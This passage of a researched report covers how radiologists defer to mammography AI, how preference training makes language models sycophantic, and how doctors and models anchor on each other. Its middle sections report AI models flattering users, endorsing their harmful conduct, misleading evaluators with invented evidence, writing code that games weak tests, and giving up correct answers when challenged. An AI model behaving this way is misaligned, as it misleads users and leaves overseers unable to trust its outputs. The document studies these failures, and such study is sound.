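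Readers' reliance on the AI may also have changed during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference of about 20% that fell just short of statistical significance. Over the whole trial, the difference was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing recalled women diagnosed with cancer. Radiologists see the AI's correct alarms confirmed this way but rarely learn of its misses, so their trust could grow faster than the evidence justifies.

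### PRAIM: a warning after the radiologist has decided

PRAIM followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and its authors include staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI system. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose between an ordinary image viewer and one with AI. A mammogram counted towards the AI group if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

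The AI viewer gave radiologists two kinds of help. It labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal", which came to 57% of the total, and it held back a warning about the most suspicious 1.5%. The warning, which Eisemann and colleagues call a "safety net", works as follows:

1. The AI scores the mammogram. If the score is above a high threshold, the software prepares a warning but does not show it.
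2. The radiologist reads the mammogram and decides whether it is suspicious.
3. If the radiologist finds it suspicious, no warning appears. If the radiologist passes it, the software displays an alert and outlines the area that the AI considers suspicious.
4. The radiologist looks again and either accepts the warning or keeps the original decision.
5. If the radiologist accepts, the case goes to a consensus conference, where at least three radiologists decide whether to recall the woman.

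The AI group contained 260,739 women, for whom the warnings had these results:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Radiologist passed the mammogram and saw the warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one in 11 of the warnings that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas nearly all of the older CAD software's marks were false. The warnings appeared on fewer than one mammogram in 100, so radiologists could take each one seriously.

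Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This may be an overestimate because every woman had two readers, and the other reader might have flagged some of the same cancers. The study also cannot show whether radiologists were right to reject the remaining 1,156 warnings. Some may have concerned cancers that appeared later, which Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

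The delay keeps the warning from influencing the radiologist's first judgment, but the "normal" labels can still influence it because they appear in the list of cases before the radiologist opens an image. A radiologist who sees no label knows that the AI was not confident the mammogram was normal. PRAIM did not compare late warnings with early ones. Researchers have made that comparison only in smaller laboratory tests.

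After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. As in MASAI, some of the additional cancers may therefore be ones that would never have harmed anyone.

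The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the mammograms labelled "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This moved suspicious cases into the control group and made the AI group look healthier than it was. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis. Their checks suggest the new method removed the bias, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

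### What PRAIM's control group reveals about the AI's misses

PRAIM has one advantage over MASAI for studying deference. The software scored every mammogram in both groups but showed the results only to radiologists who used the AI viewer. This makes it possible to compare what happened to mammograms the software rated "normal" when at least one of the two readers could see the rating and when neither could. The rates below come from the published counts.

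| Mammograms the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in examinations the AI had rated normal, but they found 20. This is consistent with the label having reassured them, though the shortfall of about 16 is small compared with the 204 cancers diagnosed after warnings.

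But the evidence for deference is weak. The counts are small enough that chance could just about explain the difference, and they are not adjusted for differences between the groups. A radiologist who saw something worrying on a mammogram labelled "normal" might also have switched to the ordinary viewer to report it, which would have moved the cancer to the control group if the other reader was not using AI either. Radiologists also sent slightly more mammograms to consensus conferences, when they should have sent fewer if the label had simply made them pass more.

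The comparison could also understate the effect of the label. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other did not see the AI's result, and could still catch a cancer that the label had led the first to miss. If both had seen the label, it could have swayed them in the same direction.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a label nor a warning. The label may have made them hurry, or the labelled mammograms may have been easier to read. Eisemann and colleagues cannot tell which, because they could not measure reading times in the control group. They suggest that the label may "exploit automation bias" to prevent false alarms, but the unadjusted recall rates do not show this effect.

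They also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the AI rated normal. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group found only about one cancer for every 7,700 of these mammograms. If the "normal" label did discourage them from looking closely, it could partly explain why reading these mammograms seems to achieve so little.

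### ScreenTrustCAD: findings made only by AI

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) describe the ScreenTrustCAD trial in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, without access to one another's decisions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI's scores and marks only in this discussion. Lunit partly funded the study.

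Every woman went through the same procedure, so there was no random assignment. Dembrower and colleagues worked out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion and counted the cancers found among them.

| Readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
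| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist did, and it marked the right place each time. The radiologists flagged 23 that the AI did not. They had judged those 23 mammograms without seeing an AI result that could have reassured them, whereas a reader in MASAI would have seen the AI's score before deciding.

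Hiding the AI's result kept the first readings independent, but radiologists could still dismiss a correct finding during the discussion. The AI alone flagged 1,898 mammograms, a figure obtained by subtraction. After discussion, radiologists recalled only 87 of these women, 19 of whom had cancer. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* report a later analysis that compared these cases with those that radiologists had flagged.

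| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |

Women flagged only by the AI were about a third as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by one radiologist. Yet about 1% of the AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of the flags raised by one radiologist alone. After discussion, women flagged by two radiologists were also recalled more often than women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, although cancer was ten times as common among the recalled women in the latter group.

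Dembrower and colleagues think the discussions of these cases were "nudged towards a negative decision" because the participants knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. The participants may therefore have deferred to their colleagues rather than to the AI, much as Dutch second readers seem to have deferred to colleagues who had judged a mammogram normal.

However, the figures do not prove that the discussions were too strict. The AI might have flagged a few alarming cases, which the radiologists recalled, and many harmless ones, which they correctly dismissed. Cancer would then be common among the recalled women even if recalling more women would have found nothing. Settling the question would require knowing how many of the 1,811 women whose AI flags were dismissed had cancer, but few of them had any further tests. Dembrower and colleagues planned to look for later cancers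 among women whom the radiologists had discussed but not recalled.

The AI may also respond to signs that people cannot see or interpret. Radiologists who look at the marked area and find nothing unusual have little reason to recall the woman unless they trust the AI's score. Requiring radiologists to confirm every AI finding protects against false alarms, but it limits the benefit of an AI that can detect cancers they cannot.

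According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the first results also raised the opposite concern, that radiologists agreed too readily with the AI's mistaken flags. This is unlikely to have been the main problem in the discussions, because the recall rate for flags from the AI alone was low.

ScreenTrustCAD separates the radiologists' first judgments from the AI's more clearly than MASAI or PRAIM, but it did not test whether seeing the AI's result would have changed those judgments. It also could not compare interval cancers between the combinations of readers, because all the women had the same screening. A clinic that replaced one radiologist with AI might handle the AI's findings differently, because the radiologists discussing a mammogram flagged only by AI would know that one colleague, rather than two, had judged it normal.

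### How screening can improve while readers defer

An AI system can help readers on the cancers it detects and harm them on the ones it misses. Total detection rises as long as

P(Ms) × gain > P(Mf) × loss

As before, P(Ms) is the share of cancers the machine marks, and P(Mf) is the share it misses. The gain is the rise in readers' sensitivity on the marked cancers, and the loss is the fall in their sensitivity on the missed ones.

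The following example uses invented numbers for 100 cancers, of which the AI detects 80. The middle column assumes that readers find only half as many of the 20 that the AI misses as they would without the AI. The last column assumes that the AI does not affect how they read the mammograms with those 20 cancers.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI, readers defer | Found with AI, readers do not defer |
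|---|---|---|---|
| AI detects the cancer (80) | 66 | 76 | 72 |
| AI misses the cancer (20) | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| All cancers (100) | 74 | 80 | 80 |

Sensitivity rises from 74% to 80% in both cases, close to the change in MASAI. Overall results like MASAI's could therefore occur whether or not readers defer heavily. The coherence index t would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0.75 if readers defer heavily and 0.50 if they don't, compared with 0.43 without AI.

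Readers' sensitivity to cancers that the AI missed fell by almost half in the Nottingham experiment, so a halving is a plausible size for the effect. The large trials don't necessarily contradict that result, because an AI would probably miss a smaller share of cancers in a clinic than in that test set.

In the middle column, deference still causes readers to miss some cancers. If they had found 76 of the cancers that the AI detected and kept finding eight of its misses, the total would have been 84. The benefit also depends on the AI's accuracy. If readers responded the same way to an AI that missed more than about 38% of cancers, using it would make screening worse. A change of software or X-ray equipment could bring a programme to that point even if its readers' habits stayed the same.

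Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, simulated ways of adding AI to a screening programme. Automation bias improved the results of single readers but worsened those of procedures with more than one reader. This is probably because a single reader can gain by following a more accurate machine, whereas a group that follows it loses some of the benefit of separate opinions.

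### EDITH: AI before or after the reader

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will test two positions for AI in the same trial. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's official registry entry, it plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 UK screening centres. Fiona Gilbert, who led CADET II, is one of its scientific contacts. The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three procedures:

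- In the control group, two people read each mammogram without AI.
- In the first AI group, one person reads the mammogram and the AI then looks for cancers that the reader may have missed. It takes the place of the second reader.
- In the second AI group, the AI first rates the likelihood of cancer as high or low, and readers know the result. One person reads the low-likelihood mammograms and two read the others.

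Disagreements about recall go to arbitration. In the second AI group, mammograms that the AI rates as very likely to show cancer go to arbitration even if both readers would pass them. The readers therefore cannot dismiss the AI's strongest findings on their own, although the arbitrators still can, as happened in the discussions in Stockholm.

Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random. The main outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. The researchers will treat one additional cancer found per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept an AI procedure if it adds no more than two recalls per 1,000.

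EDITH has started but has no results yet. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that centres have a short set-up period in which two people read each mammogram as usual and may also consider the AI's result. On 4 December 2026, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that recruitment had begun. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, according to the registry. The main analysis will come before data on interval cancers are complete, and a later analysis will include at least three years of follow-up or a second round of screening.

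The trial could eventually save a large amount of work. In *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, the UK government says the aim is for one specialist to read each mammogram instead of two. But the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the technology will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

EDITH's main results will not isolate deference either. The researchers plan to compare each AI group with the control group, and the two AI groups differ in the number of readers, the rules for arbitration, and what readers know. If AI before the reader finds fewer cancers than AI after the reader, any of these differences could be the cause.

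In a smaller study planned for the end of the trial, the researchers will run AI products from several companies on stored mammograms to compare their accuracy. If they include all three groups, they could identify the cancers that a given AI rates as low-likelihood and check how often readers found them with and without knowing its result. This would repeat the comparison from PRAIM's control group, but with random assignment and with data on interval cancers, which would show how many cancers both the readers and the AI had missed. The registry also lists reader behaviour as an outcome, including how it varies with experience, AI product and reading time.

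## How training on human approval teaches a model to agree

Unlike the AI systems in the screening trials, a language model can respond to the user's opinion, and its developers may have trained it on people's ratings of its answers. If people rate agreement highly, the model learns to agree. In a well-known case of this in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

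### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

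By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, gives a simpler explanation, that the update relied too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a test that separates the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

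Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' positive response rather than the experts' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

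The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up ratings it had used in training, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. If users reward agreement, a more sycophantic model does better in such a trial. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

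### How a slight preference grows during training

The usual method of training on approval is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

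Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. Write r(y) for the score of an answer y. In the most widely used reward models, the chance that people prefer y to another answer, z, depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

If the third step works perfectly, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

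(original probability of y) × e^(β × r(y))

where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time. Raters who compare the two answers choose the agreeing one 55% of the time, which gives it a score about 0.2 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β.

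| Strength of training, β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Strong training turns the raters' slight preference for agreement into a clear majority of sycophantic answers. If 55% of the raters had preferred the correction instead, the same training at β = 10 would have cut sycophantic answers to about 3%.

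Real models can give many different answers, so light training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones, regardless of which kind wins more comparisons. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh many agreeing answers that they slightly prefer. If the original model is so confident that it almost never agrees with the false belief, training has very little agreement to amplify.

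Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement higher than correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

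The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less on the others. Training on approval can thus make a model more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is greater when people rate answers to their own questions, because they are then judging whether the model should have agreed with them. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects such ratings.

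### How much raters favour agreement

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found several forms of sycophancy. The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy on factual questions fell by up to 27% when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet if asked. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

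To find out whether human ratings could lead models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the effect was modest. People also favoured truthful answers.

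In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher almost half the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

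In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. They scored how much each answer agreed with the user, and compared the answers raters preferred with those they rejected.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
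|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made false claims about moral or personal matters, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims. The bias therefore depends on who the raters are and what they are judging.

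Replacing people with an AI rater does not necessarily remove the bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from another language model that followed written marking criteria. They selected values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness. Criteria that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

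### Why agreeable models earn trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how people respond when AI models endorse their behaviour. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. On average, the models endorsed users' actions or plans 49% more often than people did. In disputes from a Reddit forum where members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the user 51% of the time.

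The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who used the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

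The participants were discussing personal disputes, so the trust ratings may partly reflect how unpleasant criticism is, and a professional checking a factual answer might respond differently. But the experiments show that people can give higher ratings to advice that makes their judgment worse. In one experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI system instead of a person did not reduce its effect. The adviser's agreement had a stronger effect on participants who thought it was more objective, which suggests that sycophancy does the most harm when people mistake it for an independent opinion.

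### Sycophancy before preference training

Raters' bias accounts for only part of a model's sycophancy. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then usually have it imitate example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning, before using reinforcement learning to train it on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so the earlier steps probably contributed.

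*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. In one test, a user disputed the model's answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The table gives the paper's rate of sycophantic changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | After learning to predict text | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final version |
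|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training reduced this form of sycophancy in two of the models and slightly increased it in the third. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models agreed with users' opinions and excessively validated users' behaviour. Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after fine-tuning as in their final versions.

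One reason may be that fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, depending on the model. The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user. In each model, the four datasets that activated this pattern most all came from fine-tuning.

However, human approval may have influenced the fine-tuning data indirectly, because many of the example conversations came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training. The three models in the study are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The results do not rule out OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, since a company can make an already sycophantic model more sycophantic by changing its rewards.

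### When raters approve wrong answers

Raters also make mistakes because they lack the time or information to check an answer. If they approve wrong answers that look right, training can teach the model to produce more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

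The researchers trained one version of the story model with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. People checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

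Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The table shows how often they accepted answers to questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
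|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The story model gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the result.

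Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the training code and reported serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether the argument was true. Wen's team told Chandna's team that the reward model's limited information was part of the design.

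Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes, using the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had not improved in the original experiment. They found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with human evaluators.

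The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give the models enough information. But it does show what can happen when whatever gives the reward cannot check an answer against the facts. A reviewer who approves summaries without reading the original documents is in a similar position, and training on those approvals could favour summaries that merely sound accurate.

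### When a challenge makes the model retreat

Reviewers often test an answer by questioning it, but this test is unreliable when the model is sycophantic. They may trust the answer more if the model defends it, and conclude that it was wrong if the model backs down.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (August 2026) examined how models reconsider their work, as AI agents often do. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. After each judgment, they received either a neutral request to reconsider or a statement that the user believed the opposite. In another condition, the model listed reasons for and against its judgment before deciding again.

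After the neutral request, "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer," the models changed 4–11% of their judgments, and average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.6%. These averages imply that the models changed about 8% of their right answers and about 8% of their wrong ones, so a changed answer gave the user almost no information about whether the first one had been wrong.

When the user contradicted them, the models changed 15–34% of their judgments, and accuracy fell to 54.2%. Listing reasons did not help either; accuracy afterward was about 57%. Models that reason at length before answering were about as likely as the others to give up a right answer when contradicted.

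The figures for contradiction are not fully reliable. GPT-4.1 at first called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so the user usually argued that a review was fake. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 then changed 15.5% of its judgments and ended up calling 96.5% of the reviews genuine. That share could not have risen, because GPT-4.1 had first called only 7.5% of the reviews fake, so at least half of its changes must have been from "genuine" to "fake". The task was also very hard, and all six models are now old. Models that are more confident in their answers might change them less often.

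A reviewer who challenges a model's answers can make them less accurate. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the reviewer challenges every answer. If the model reverses a quarter of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, it will lose 20 right answers and correct only five wrong ones, so its accuracy will fall from 80% to 65%. The 75 answers it keeps will be no more trustworthy than before, because 60 of them, or 80%, are right.

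Challenging a model's answer helps expose errors only if the model backs down more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Pointing to specific evidence may help, because the model then has something to check. If the reviewer only expresses doubt, the model may abandon a correct answer, and the reviewer may take the change as proof that the doubt was justified.

### Sycophancy in current models

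Sycophancy remains measurable in recent models, but the studies described here cannot show whether it has fallen over time, because they used different tests. For example, Sharma and colleagues counted how often Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake, while Naveed and Fain counted how often GPT-5.4-mini still gave the right answer after repeated challenges.

The evidence is clearer on what can reduce sycophancy within a given model. Naveed and Fain found that instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement helped reduce it. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model favour truthful answers more often by adding a request for truthfulness to each conversation it scored. Yang and colleagues found that later training made two of their three models less likely to abandon right answers.

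Developers can also change the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that, with the right penalty, training will not increase sycophancy and will otherwise change the model as little as possible. They did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a model agrees only by implication or leaves out an objection. During training, the model could also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

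Personalisation can add to a model's sycophancy after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written from the viewpoint of invented users and designed to invite agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversations containing personal details also raised it, even when they came from a different user, whereas long passages of impersonal analysis slightly lowered it. An assistant that stores details about its reviewer may therefore defer more readily than the same model in a new conversation.

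## Doctors and language models that anchor on each other

Two connected studies come closest to measuring how much doctors and language models defer to each other. One is the randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. In the other, Lopez and colleagues gave models doctors' opinions, some sound and some misleading, and recorded how the models' answers changed.

### A trial that varied who went first

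Everett and colleagues designed their trial after an earlier one in which doctors using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. They recruited 70 US doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians marked the answers without knowing whether they came from a doctor or the AI.

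In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and could read its analysis before answering. The other 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the same system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
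| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 90% score that the trial's abstract reports for the AI alone is a median (89.5%, rounded up), whereas the doctors' scores are means. The AI's mean score was only slightly higher than that of the doctors who used it, and the difference could be due to chance.

The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's first answers, because the trial had no separate group without AI. Some of that group's improvement may therefore have come from the doctors looking at the case a second time.

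The overall difference between the two AI groups could also be due to chance. But doctors in the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most directly affect a patient. The true difference could be from about 1 to 16 points.

In the doctor-first group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Eleven of those 12 fell by only one point out of four. Fourteen of the 43 doctors asked the AI no questions after reading its analysis, but all 14 changed their answers.

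Several factors could explain why the AI-first group made better decisions. The AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors, so relying on it would usually have helped. Doctors who had already written an answer may have been reluctant to change it. The AI may also have given the doctor-first group less useful advice because it had seen their answers. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

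### How the doctor's answers entered the model's analysis

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the model was not analysing cases independently, although its instructions required it to. Everett and colleagues therefore compared 29 of the model's analyses from each group, all of the same two cases, with doctors' initial answers.

The AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI did. Doctors in the AI-first group had not yet given their own opinions, so the researchers compared the AI's analyses in that group with answers from doctors in the other group. The 3% therefore estimates how often the AI would have listed all three diagnoses without seeing them. The AI's analysis included all the doctor's next steps 52% of the time when the doctor went first and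 24% when the AI did.

The researchers planned this analysis after the trial, and it covers only two cases. Lopez and colleagues later provided stronger evidence by giving GPT-4o 67 sets of answers from doctors in the trial. For each set, they ran the model 20 times with the case alone and 20 times with the doctor's answers added. The model's list of diagnoses shared at least three with the doctor's list in 8.3% of runs without the answers and 79.4% of runs with them.

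Going first thus protects the doctor's judgment but gives the model an answer to copy. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia, but the patient has a blood clot in the lung. If she gives the model only the case, it may suggest the clot. If she also includes her diagnosis, the model is more likely to list pneumonia too, and she may mistake this for confirmation.

In the doctor-first group, 97% of doctors agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of this confidence may have come from seeing the AI repeat their own answers.

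A few doctors in this group avoided both kinds of anchoring by mistake. Six people did not fully follow the instructions, and some of them pasted in the case without their answers.

### What models do with good and bad opinions

For their main experiment, Lopez and colleagues used 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

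- The model received only the case.
- The model also received expert input, which consisted of the diagnoses that the doctors in the published report had considered, including the correct one, and suitable next steps.
- The model received misleading input, which was the same list without the correct diagnosis, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

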